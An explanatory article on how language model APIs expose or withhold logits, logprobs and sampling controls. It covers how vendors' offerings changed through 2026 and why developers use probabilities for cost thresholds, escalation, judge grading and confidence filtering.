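# Access to token probabilities and sampling control in language model APIs

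## What are logits, and how does a sampler turn them into text?

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. A separate, much simpler procedure called the sampler then picks one piece. The text a user sees comes from many such picks in a row. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets a developer's program send text to the company's servers and get a response. An API can return the probabilities along with the text and let the developer adjust the sampler, or it can return only text that the company's own sampler picked.

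### One step of generation

Before a language model processes a prompt such as "The weather today is cold and", software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Raschka's August 2026 lecture *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* puts the vocabulary of a current model at about 250,000 tokens. The model takes in the numbers and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is meaningful only relative to the other logits, so adding 5 to all of them would not affect the steps that follow.

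A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are all positive and add up to 1. With $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, "grey", "windy" and "bright", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1. Anything below 0.67 gives "grey", anything from there to 0.91 gives "windy", and the rest gives "bright". Software appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model on the longer text, repeating this until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end.

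Each drawn token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one odd draw can affect everything after it. Raschka simulates 10,000 draws for "The capital of Germany is", where "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9%, and gets "Berlin" 9,997 times and a meaningless fragment three times. But if each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token text has a 63% chance of containing some, which is why hardly anyone samples from the raw probabilities.

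### Sampling settings

In *Beyond Temperature* (2026), a student project at Berkeley, the usual sampler divides the logits by a number called the temperature, applies a rule that discards some tokens, takes the softmax, and draws a token from the resulting probabilities. People choose the temperature and the rule by hand after the model is trained. The table applies common choices to the same three logits. Figures are rounded, and the temperature is 1 unless otherwise noted.

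| Sampler | "grey" | "windy" | "bright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Greedy choice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Logit bias of +2 on "bright" | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

Temperature scales the gaps between logits. At temperature 1, a gap of 1 between two logits makes the higher-scoring token 2.72 times as likely as the other. At 0.5 the gap doubles and the ratio rises to 7.39; at 2 the gap halves and the ratio falls to 1.65. Low temperatures therefore favour the most likely token, and high ones give less likely tokens a better chance.

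Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, and sampling approaches this as the temperature nears zero. It often suits one-word answers, but searching for the most probable wording works badly for longer text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which keeps several partial texts (32 in this case) and looks for the most probable whole, produced a sentence that repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Part of the reason is that, for nearly every phrase they tried, each repeat made the next one more probable. Drawing from the full distribution failed in the opposite way, with a passage about Bolivian cattle that speak a "beautiful, paradisiacal" language. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the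 distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together come up often.

Top-k and top-p both cut off that tail. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. No single k suits every step. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would do, while a large k lets in junk where only one or two make sense, and the rescaling then raises the junk's probability. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, also called nucleus sampling, to fix this. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set changes with the shape of the distribution. In the three-token example, top-p with p = 0.85 keeps one token at temperature 0.5, two at temperature 1 and all three at temperature 2, whereas top-k with k = 2 would keep two each time.

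With a logit bias, the caller names a token and an amount, and the API adds that amount to the token's logit before sampling. A bias of 2 on "bright" multiplies its odds by 7.39 and raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.42, level with "grey". Unlike temperature, top-k and top-p, a bias can move a less probable token past a more probable one. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, biases can range from −100 to 100, and values at either end should ban or force a token.

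### Why APIs report logprobs

APIs that report probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, or logprobs. In the example, these are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. A logprob of 0 means the token has a probability of 1, and more negative values mean lower probabilities.

Logarithms keep the probability of a long text from becoming too small to store. The probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, and this product shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. For example, a text of 1,100 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a probability of about 10 to the power −331, which the standard number format in most programming languages would round to zero. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, which here is about −762.

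OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) adds up the logprobs of a 14-token reply containing a blue heart emoji and its name. Every token has a probability of at least 89%, but the logprobs sum to about −0.33, which makes the whole reply 72.19% probable. Each token's logprob is at most zero, so longer texts tend to have lower sums, and developers who compare texts of different lengths often use the average logprob per token instead. These numbers measure how probable the wording is. Calibration is the separate question of whether they also track how likely an answer is to be correct.

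Converting logits to logprobs loses almost no information. A token's logprob is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token at that step (2.41 in the example), so the order of the tokens and the gaps between their scores stay the same. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model before and after extra training to find out what the training was for. One version of the method needs only the ranking of tokens, so it works equally well with logits or logprobs. The number of tokens an API returns matters much more than which of the two it reports. If it returns only the top five from each version of the model and the two lists have no tokens in common, there is little to compare.

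### Six permissions

"Access" to a model's probabilities can mean at least six things, and a vendor can grant several of them separately:

- changing sampling settings, where the caller sends numbers such as a temperature and gets back text
- reading the top few logprobs, where the caller also gets the most probable tokens at each step, with their logprobs
- adding a logit bias to tokens of the caller's choosing
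- scoring supplied text, where the caller provides the continuation as well as the prompt and learns how probable the model makes it
- receiving every logit at every step
- holding the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and running it on one's own machines

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) has a similar list for outside evaluators. It includes changing the sampler, viewing logprobs and viewing logits as separate items in a "grey-box" tier, between seeing only outputs and having full access to the model's internals. It does not include logit bias or scoring, but both should be listed separately too.

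Scoring a sentence means finding how probable the model considers it, which differs from reading the top logprobs because the sentence may contain tokens outside that list. According to OpenAI's reference page, the list holds at most 20 tokens, and any other token gets a placeholder of −9999. The full vocabulary has perhaps 250,000 tokens. Inspect, the testing toolkit of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has a function for scoring supplied text, but according to UK AISI's *Perplexity* page it works through only two of the toolkit's many connections: vLLM, a program for running open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and Amazon's SageMaker service running vLLM.

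One permission can also partly substitute for another. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) describes an experiment that asked Google and OpenAI models the same questions. Google's scoring interface took up to four candidate tokens and returned the logprob of each. OpenAI's API had no equivalent, so the researchers added a bias of 100 to every candidate to make sure it appeared in the response. An equal bias on "windy" and "bright" would leave "windy" 2.72 times as likely as "bright", as before. But if the API computes its logprobs after adding the bias, the two will seem to share all the probability when the model gave them only a third of it, which hides its preference for something else.

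A developer who receives every logit and can send any text as a prompt has the first four permissions at once. They can apply a temperature or a bias themselves, get as many logprobs as they want, and score a text one token at a time. Sending every logit takes a lot of data, though. At two bytes each, 250,000 logits take up half a megabyte for each token of output.

A developer who holds the weights can also inspect the model's internal state, retrain the model, and keep using it whatever the vendor later decides. *Beyond Temperature* shows how this access can improve sampling. The students left Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, unchanged and trained a tiny extra network to reshape the logits at each token according to the model's internal state, which an API's temperature setting cannot do. Average accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 23% at the best single temperature to 52%,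 nearly matching the 53% they got from retraining the whole model.

### What post-training and hidden reasoning change

The account so far applies to a model that has only had its initial training on a large body of text. Vendors then put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and often to reason, but also narrows its choices. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this narrowing as the effective number of options per token, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. (In the three-token example, it is 2.3.) Post-training typically divided this number by between two and five, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Sampling settings then have less effect. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped discarding improbable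 tokens, the original Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5% on science and maths questions, while the post-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Small models remain more sensitive to these settings after post-training. The post-trained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

Logprobs are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, this chain can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. OpenAI's API does not show it, though people who run gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, can see the raw chain, as OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. A logprob on the final answer is conditional on the one chain the model wrote. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the model's overall probability for an answer as an average of the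 answer's probability given each chain the model might have written, weighted by the probability of that chain.

The two probabilities can differ widely. Suppose 60% of chains lead to "yes" and 40% to "no", and each chain makes its own conclusion 99% probable. Any single run will show 99% for its answer, though the overall probability of "yes" is about 60%. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found something close to this in models that take images as well as text. After a model had answered and reasoned for one round, the logprob of its next answer moved almost to zero, which made the model appear nearly certain. Averaging over several independently sampled chains, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) does, gives a better estimate but requires running the model several times. According to UK AISI's *Reasoning* page, OpenAI's API rejects requests for temperature, top-p or logprobs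 while its recent models reason, so the problem may not arise with them.

Vendors, developers and outside evaluators disagree about which of the six permissions a vendor should sell, and whether every customer should be able to buy the same ones. Logprobs let an evaluator measure a model's behaviour directly instead of estimating it from repeated samples, but they can also help a competitor work out the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge both uses. A fixed interface gives every customer the vendor's own sampler and keeps the logprobs private, but it also prevents developers from setting a threshold on a probability the model has already computed.

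## What do the main APIs expose today, and what have they withdrawn?

In 2020, developers using GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, could adjust the sampler, read logprobs and score their own sentences, but those using GPT-6 Astra in December 2026 can do none of these. Anthropic and Google have also withdrawn access over the past two years, at different times and in different ways. Open-weight models are the main exception, because whoever runs them decides what to expose.

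### From GPT-3 to the first reasoning models

OpenAI opened its API in June 2020 with GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text it received. Users could request the logprobs of the most probable tokens at each step. They could also set an option called echo, which returned the prompt along with the continuation, including a logprob for each prompt token. With echo on, users could score existing text without generating more. Researchers ran multiple-choice tests this way, scoring each possible answer and taking the most probable one.

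In March 2023 OpenAI began selling the model behind ChatGPT through a new chat interface. Developers could still set the temperature and top-p and add a logit bias, but they got no logprobs and no echo option, which had let them score text they supplied. That November OpenAI promised to restore logprobs, which it said could help with features such as search autocomplete, and it did so in December. The restored logprobs covered only tokens the model generated, so developers still could not use them to score their own text. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024 after researchers used them to recover part of a model's parameters.

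A bigger change came in September 2024 with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI fixed the model's temperature and top-p at 1 and offered no logprobs. It described these as limits of the beta release, but kept them long after the beta ended. GPT-5, released in August 2025, also had no logprobs, as developers reported in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

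OpenAI then restored some of this access. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, added a reasoning effort of "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer confirmed that GPT-5.1 returned logprobs again, although OpenAI had not announced this as a feature.

### What each vendor offers now

OpenAI's rule still depends on whether the model reasons. Its migration guide, *Using GPT-6*, requires developers to remove temperature, top-p and logprobs from any request whose reasoning effort is not "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never allow these settings. Developers who want token probabilities from the GPT-6 family therefore have to use a lesser model with its reasoning switched off. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also lists in its API reference,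 presumably doesn't allow these settings either, unless it can run without reasoning. The guide has no rule on logit bias, which OpenAI's earlier reasoning models rejected.

Anthropic's API does not provide logprobs. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains how to run programs written for OpenAI's API on its Claude models. It lists requests for logprobs and logit bias as "Ignored" and the logprobs field in the response as "Always empty".

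Anthropic did offer sampling settings, but withdrew them in steps. From Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, a request could set temperature or top-p but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025). Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April 2026, rejected any non-default value of temperature, top-p or top-k. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record the same restriction for Opus 4.8 in May, Sonnet 5 in June and Haiku 5.5 in October. In August 2026 Anthropic also removed the three settings from its Python library. Some older models, including Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, still accept them.

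The defaults are public. On newer Claude models, Anthropic accepts only a top-p of 0.99 and a temperature of 1, and lowers higher temperatures to 1. The sampler therefore uses nearly the model's own probabilities, cutting off roughly the least likely 1% of the probability at each step. In Raschka's example, where "Berlin" has a probability of 99.9%, this would leave "Berlin" as the only choice. OpenAI may do something similar. A developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that OpenAI's API used to reject every top-p except 0.98.

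Google has been less consistent about providing logprobs. Around 24 October 2025, developers using Gemini 2.5 Flash through the Gemini API began to get an error saying that logprobs were not enabled. In the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, they said they could find no announcement of the change. One of them found that Gemini 2.5 Pro still returned logprobs through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses. In 2026, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that neither service returned logprobs for the newer models, and asked whether this was a bug. Google staff replied "WAI" ("working as intended") and said that 3.X models no longer return logprobs.

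Google has also started to ignore sampling settings in some models. Requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can still include temperature, top-p and top-k, but the settings have no effect, according to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. Neither this change nor the forum reply covers Gemini 4 Argon, which Google (2026) says became generally available on 13 October.

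| Models | Sampling settings | Top logprobs | Scoring supplied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only at effort "none" | Only at effort "none" | No |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and later models | Error unless default | No | No |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Temperature or top-p, not both | No | No |
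| Google: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite | Accepted but ignored | No | No |
| Open-weight models run on one's own vLLM server | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the three companies provides all the logits or the weights for the models in the table. A developer who runs an open-weight model on vLLM can use all the sampling settings, add a logit bias, and get logprobs for the prompt as well as the output. By default vLLM returns at most 20 logprobs per token, but whoever runs the server can raise the limit.

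A company that publishes a model's weights can still restrict its own API. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, anyone could download the weights and read every logit, but DeepSeek's own API for the model ignored temperature and top-p and returned an error if a developer requested logprobs. Mistral and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, also publish weights, so developers who can afford the hardware are not limited to what those companies' APIs offer.

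Software that connects to a hosted model may offer settings that the model rejects or ignores. TanStack, a maker of programming libraries, lists a temperature setting for xAI's Grok, but also for Anthropic and Gemini, whose newer models reject or ignore it. The listing shows that the library will send the number to Grok, but not that Grok uses it.

### The reasons vendors give

The vendors have explained very little about these restrictions. OpenAI gives no reason for its rule in the GPT-6 guide, and Google staff gave none for ending logprobs. Anthropic tells developers in its Sonnet 5 guide to remove the sampling settings and "use prompting to guide the model's behavior instead", without saying why. Its *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* has nearly the same sentence, also without a reason.

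Some developers set the temperature to 0 to get the same output every time. According to *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), a third-party guide, Anthropic says this never guaranteed identical outputs. That is correct, because small rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and everything after that token may then differ. But the setting did make outputs more alike, which was useful to people who wanted consistency, and others raised the temperature because they wanted variety.

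Google has come closest to giving a technical reason. When it launched Gemini 3 in November 2025, it advised developers to leave the temperature at 1 and warned that lower values could make the model repeat itself or do worse at maths and reasoning. This is a reasonable case for discouraging low temperatures, but a weaker one for ignoring the setting on every request, including those that need no reasoning. It does not apply to logprobs, because returning them leaves the output unchanged.

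Hidden reasoning is another possible explanation, since a logprob on a final answer depends on the particular chain of reasoning before it. This fits OpenAI's current rule but not the case of GPT-5-chat, a variant that answered without reasoning and, according to a developer in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, also returned no logprobs. The developer guessed that OpenAI had dropped them to avoid revealing details of its models, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

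Anthropic blocks some requests to Claude Fable 5, one of its larger models, under terms that forbid customers to reverse-engineer or duplicate model outputs. In its migration guides, Anthropic does not cite copying as a reason for restricting sampling settings. It does not mention watermarking there either, although it warns elsewhere that non-default settings can make its text watermark unreliable on older models.

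### Effort levels and other replacements

The main control that vendors now offer is effort, a named level that sets how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic uses the same five names, and announced xhigh when it launched Opus 4.7, a model without adjustable sampling. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced Google's equivalent, thinking_level, as a limit on the depth of the model's reasoning.

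Lowering effort makes answers faster and cheaper, but unlike temperature, effort is not designed to control how much answers vary from one run to the next. It also has no fixed definition. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits in any model, whereas the effect of "medium" effort depends on how the vendor trained the particular model. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* warns that the model's effort levels produce different amounts of reasoning from the same levels on Sonnet 5, and advises developers to test them again. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, while the model tends to reason more at any given level, according to *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

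Claude's reasoning controls have also moved from numbers to named levels. Developers could previously set a reasoning budget in tokens, but newer models reject this setting. Anthropic says there is no fixed way to convert a budget into an effort level, and recommends trying two or three levels and comparing the results.

OpenAI also has a verbosity setting, which controls the length of the answer. OpenRouter, which resells access to many vendors' models, turns a verbosity setting into an effort level when it passes a request to Claude, so a developer who asks for a shorter answer may also get less reasoning.

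Developers also used logit bias to force answers into a fixed form, which structured output now does for them. The developer supplies a schema, such as a field that can hold only "spam" or "not spam", and the vendor's software typically blocks any token that would break it, in effect applying a strong logit bias. Anthropic recommends structured output for controlling format, and tools with a fixed list of values for classification. Either way, the developer gets a valid label without its probability, so a message with a 51% probability of being spam looks the same as one with 99%.

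Anthropic has removed two other ways of steering an answer. One is prefill, in which the developer writes the opening words of Claude's reply and the model continues it. Anthropic has rejected prefill since Sonnet 4.6. The other is forced tool use, which makes the model call an outside program instead of replying in text. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 no longer allow it, though Haiku 5.5 does. Anthropic's suggested replacements for both include written instructions. These are often enough, but the model can fail to follow them, whereas a prefilled word is certain to appear.

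### What broke

Some of the changes broke programs immediately. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a user of the code editor Cursor tried the model through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, and got the error "temperature is deprecated for this model" because Cursor was still sending a temperature with every request. In the thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, Cursor's staff called this a bug on their side, and another user said their team had to switch to Anthropic's own coding tool to try the model. Cursor later fixed the bug. The AI module for Drupal, a system for building websites, had a similar fault. According to siva01, the module's assistant could not use GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 because it always sent a top-p value.

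These failures were easy to notice, but Google's newer models ignore temperature, top-p and top-k without returning an error or warning. EvoLink, a company that sells model access, ranked five changes in these models by how a developer would find out about them. It considered this one the most dangerous because it is silent, while most of the others cause the request to fail. Suppose a company sorts customer complaints with the temperature at 0. After moving to Gemini 3.6 Flash, it would be sampling at Google's default, and the same borderline complaint might go to one department the first time and another the next.

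The same model can also behave differently depending on where a developer buys access. Anthropic's API returns an error for a temperature of 0.7 on Opus 4.7, while OpenRouter accepts the request and drops the setting. A developer who tests a program through OpenRouter could conclude the setting works, then see every request fail after switching to Anthropic's API.

Even where OpenAI still allows logprobs, they have not always worked. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer tested four models with reasoning switched off. All four returned a logprob for the generated token. GPT-5.1 also returned the top five alternatives, but requests for two or more failed with a server error on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20, while GPT-5.4-mini still failed. A server error suggests a fault rather than a policy, but developers complained that they could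 not tell whether OpenAI meant to allow these requests.

Because OpenAI's defaults change between models, code that sets a temperature can stop working when only the model's name changes. In *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, a developer pointed out that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature when the request does not mention reasoning, but GPT-5.5 does not, because its default reasoning effort is different. Another developer could not find an official list of which models accept which settings, so forum members made their own. *Request for Compatibility Matrix* contains a table of effort levels for 22 models and a program that picks the nearest level each model supports.

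Lost logprobs are harder to work around than a rejected temperature. A developer can delete the temperature from a request in a minute and the program will run again, though its answers may vary more. The developer who started the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* had been using logprobs to estimate how far to trust a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, and had to remove the estimate when moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini. The developer asked for other ways to score confidence, but the reply only explained why the logprobs had gone.

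## Why would a developer want probabilities instead of an answer?

A yes-or-no answer combines an estimate of how likely something is with a decision about whether that is likely enough to act on. A model can make the estimate from the text it receives, but the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. That varies between applications, and the developer usually knows it much better than the vendor. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, gives a simple rule for combining the estimate with the severity of each mistake, but the rule requires the estimate to be a probability.

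### The cost threshold

Suppose a bank uses a model to check payments for fraud. Acting on an honest payment is a false alarm, with cost $C_F$, and letting a fraudulent one through is a miss, with cost $C_M$. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of fraud is $p$, acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$, because it is a mistake only when the payment is honest. Not acting has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Acting is therefore cheaper when $(1-p)C_F < pC_M$. Adding $pC_F$ to both sides and dividing by $C_F + C_M$ gives the threshold:

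$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

Suppose the probability of fraud is 0.20 and the bank can act in two ways. It can text the customer to confirm the payment, which is a small nuisance, so missing a fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Or it can freeze the customer's account over a small payment, so a false alarm is nine times as bad as missing a fraud.

| Action | Cost of false alarm | Cost of miss | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
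|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the customer | 1 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Freeze the account | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 0.2 |

The bank should send the text but leave the account alone. A model that gives only the more likely answer will return "no" for both actions, which is right for the account and wrong for the text. In effect, it applies a threshold of 0.5, which is correct only when the two mistakes are equally bad. At a probability of 0.02 or 0.97, the answer alone leads to the right choice for both actions, so the probability doesn't help. How useful probabilities are depends on how many cases fall between 0.5 and the developer's own threshold.

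Doctors have long reasoned that similar probabilities of disease can call for opposite actions, and *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) cites medical papers from 1959 and 1980 on this point. If missing a disease would be bad enough, even a low probability counts as high risk. The same logic applies to a program that discards irrelevant documents, one of the cases in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026). Keeping a useless document wastes some reading time, but discarding a crucial one may lose the evidence permanently, so the program should keep any document with even a modest chance of being relevant.

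The formula assumes the probabilities are accurate, but a developer can also find a threshold by trial. They run the model once on a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, store the scores, and calculate what the mistakes would have cost at each possible threshold. This only requires fraud to be more common at higher scores, so the method would still work if a score of 0.20 really meant a 5% chance of fraud. With yes-or-no answers, the same run gives only one false-alarm rate and one miss rate, and the developer has to change the prompt and rerun every case to get another pair.

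### Stating the costs in the prompt

A developer can tell the model how serious each kind of mistake is, for example "Missing a fraud is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so answer accordingly," instead of applying a fixed threshold to its probabilities. Unlike a fixed threshold, a prompt can describe consequences that are hard to put into numbers or that change with the details of a case.

However, the model then has to estimate the probability and apply the costs correctly, and the developer sees only the result. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests the two steps separately. It first asks a model for a probability. Then, in a fresh conversation, it gives the model the same evidence and the costs, and asks for both a probability and an action. If the probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40 because a miss now has a high cost, the model has confused how likely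 an event is with how bad it would be. If the probability stays at 0.20 but the action is wrong, the model has misapplied the costs. The paper reports that models fail at even these simple two-way decisions without further training, and aims to train them for the task.

A developer who has the probability can apply the costs in one line of code, the same way every time, and can change the costs later without running the model again. Asking the model to state its probability in words would allow this too, if the stated number is accurate.

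### Abstaining and escalating

Many applications have a third option, such as declining to answer or asking a person. Suppose a false alarm costs 5, a miss costs 10, and a reviewer who is always right costs 1 per case. Review is cheaper than acting when $5(1-p)$ is more than 1, which means the probability $p$ is below 0.80. It is cheaper than not acting when $10p$ is more than 1, which means $p$ is above 0.10. The program should ignore cases below 0.10, act on those above 0.80 and send the rest to the reviewer. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a similar service. According to its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, the service sends human reviewers any predictions below a confidence level the customer chooses, and can also send a random sample so that the customer can check the rest.

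The calculation for a system that answers questions is similar. If the penalty is 2 for declining and 4 for a wrong answer, the system should answer whenever it has at least a 50% chance of being right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 20, it should answer only when that chance is above 90%.

*UtilityBench* (2026) tests how well 20 models decide whether to answer when some errors are more serious than others. GPT-5.6 Sol answered more often than Gemini 3.6 Flash, which helped it when errors were minor but hurt it when they were serious. Gemini 3.6 Flash was more cautious and avoided more of the serious errors. *UtilityBench* scored each model only on whether it chose to answer, because internal confidence estimates were hard to get through the vendors' APIs. Developers face the same limit. Without probabilities, they can choose the bolder or the more cautious model and try to adjust it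 with instructions, but they can't set a confidence cut-off for each kind of question.

The reviewer can also be a larger model. Suppose a small model costs 1 per question and a large one costs 20. If the small model tries every question first and passes on the 20% where it is least confident, the average cost is 5, a quarter of the cost of sending everything to the large model. How much accuracy this preserves depends on how many of the small model's mistakes fall in that 20%. Only the small model has to expose its probabilities, so a developer could run GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off, read its logprobs, and pass the doubtful questions to GPT-6 Astra, which returns none.

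### Ranking and expected grades

Probabilities let a team rank cases when it can't review all of them. Suppose a team can read 50 of the day's 10,000 complaints, and a model marks 400 of them "urgent". The label alone gives the team no basis for choosing among those 400. With probabilities, the team can sort the complaints by how likely each is to be labeled "urgent" and read the top 50, without having to set a threshold.

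The same problem comes up when one model grades another's work, a common way to compare AI systems. Suppose the judge model grades answers from 1 to 9, and a developer who sees only text gets the most likely grade. The judge gives one answer a 7 with probability 0.40, an 8 with 0.35 and a 9 with 0.25. It gives another a 7 with probability 0.50, a 6 with 0.30 and a 5 with 0.20. The most likely grade is 7 for both, but a developer who has the probabilities can average the grades, weighted by probability, and see that the first answer scores higher, at 7.85 to 6.3.

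Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using four judge models and two sets of paired answers in which people had marked one answer of each pair as better. A judge got one point for picking the better answer and half a point for a tie. The expected grade did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judges graded each answer separately, without reasoning first, it raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the larger set from 84.0% to 88.0% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

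Nearly all of this gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the expected grade picked the better answer 72% of the time. A tie earns 50% credit, so breaking these ties accounts for about 3.7 points of the 4-point gain. The same calculation for Llama gives about 6.7 of its 7.1 points. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often with 99 grades than with 9, so a finer scale did not solve the problem.

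The gain was much smaller when GPT-4o graded both answers in a single prompt (87.4% to 87.6%). It also shrank when the judge wrote out its reasoning first. Reasoning narrowed the spread of grades, as it does with other final answers, and GPT-4o's gain on separately graded answers fell to 2.3 points. Most judges did best in this kind of grading when they skipped the reasoning and the whole distribution was used. But small models often needed the reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers directly, and one fell from 75.4% to 33.4% without it.

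A developer with the full distribution can also grade more cautiously. Wang and colleagues lowered an answer's expected grade when the judge assigned some probability to a much lower one, which added another 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama.

### Filtering attempts by confidence

Logprobs may also help a developer choose between several attempts at the same problem. A common way to improve accuracy in maths is to have a model try a problem many times and take the most common answer. This takes a lot of compute, and weak attempts count as much as good ones. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed DeepConf, a method that uses the model's confidence to discard weak attempts.

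DeepConf measures confidence at each step by averaging the logprobs of the few most likely tokens and reversing the sign. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the others then have very negative logprobs, and lower when several tokens have similar probabilities. DeepConf then averages this confidence over long stretches of the attempt. One version scores each attempt by its last 2,048 tokens, keeps the top 10% of attempts and takes a vote weighted by confidence. The table gives this version's accuracy for open-weight models on two 2025 contests, AIME and HMMT, with 512 attempts per problem.

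| Model and contest | One attempt | Ordinary vote | Vote among top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, AIME | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, HMMT | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

The AIME result is the most famous, but the contest has only 30 problems, so the improvement over ordinary voting is less than one problem. The 14-point gain for DeepSeek-8B is more impressive. In the last row, filtering made the results worse, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the model being confident in wrong answers. Keeping 90% of the attempts instead of 10% avoided that loss but usually gained little.

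DeepConf can also save money by abandoning attempts early. It completes 16 attempts to set a confidence threshold, then stops any later attempt whose confidence falls below it. On AIME, gpt-oss-120B generated 84.7% fewer tokens with this method, while its accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Some of the saving came from ending the search once the attempts largely agreed, which a developer could also do without probabilities by counting answers.

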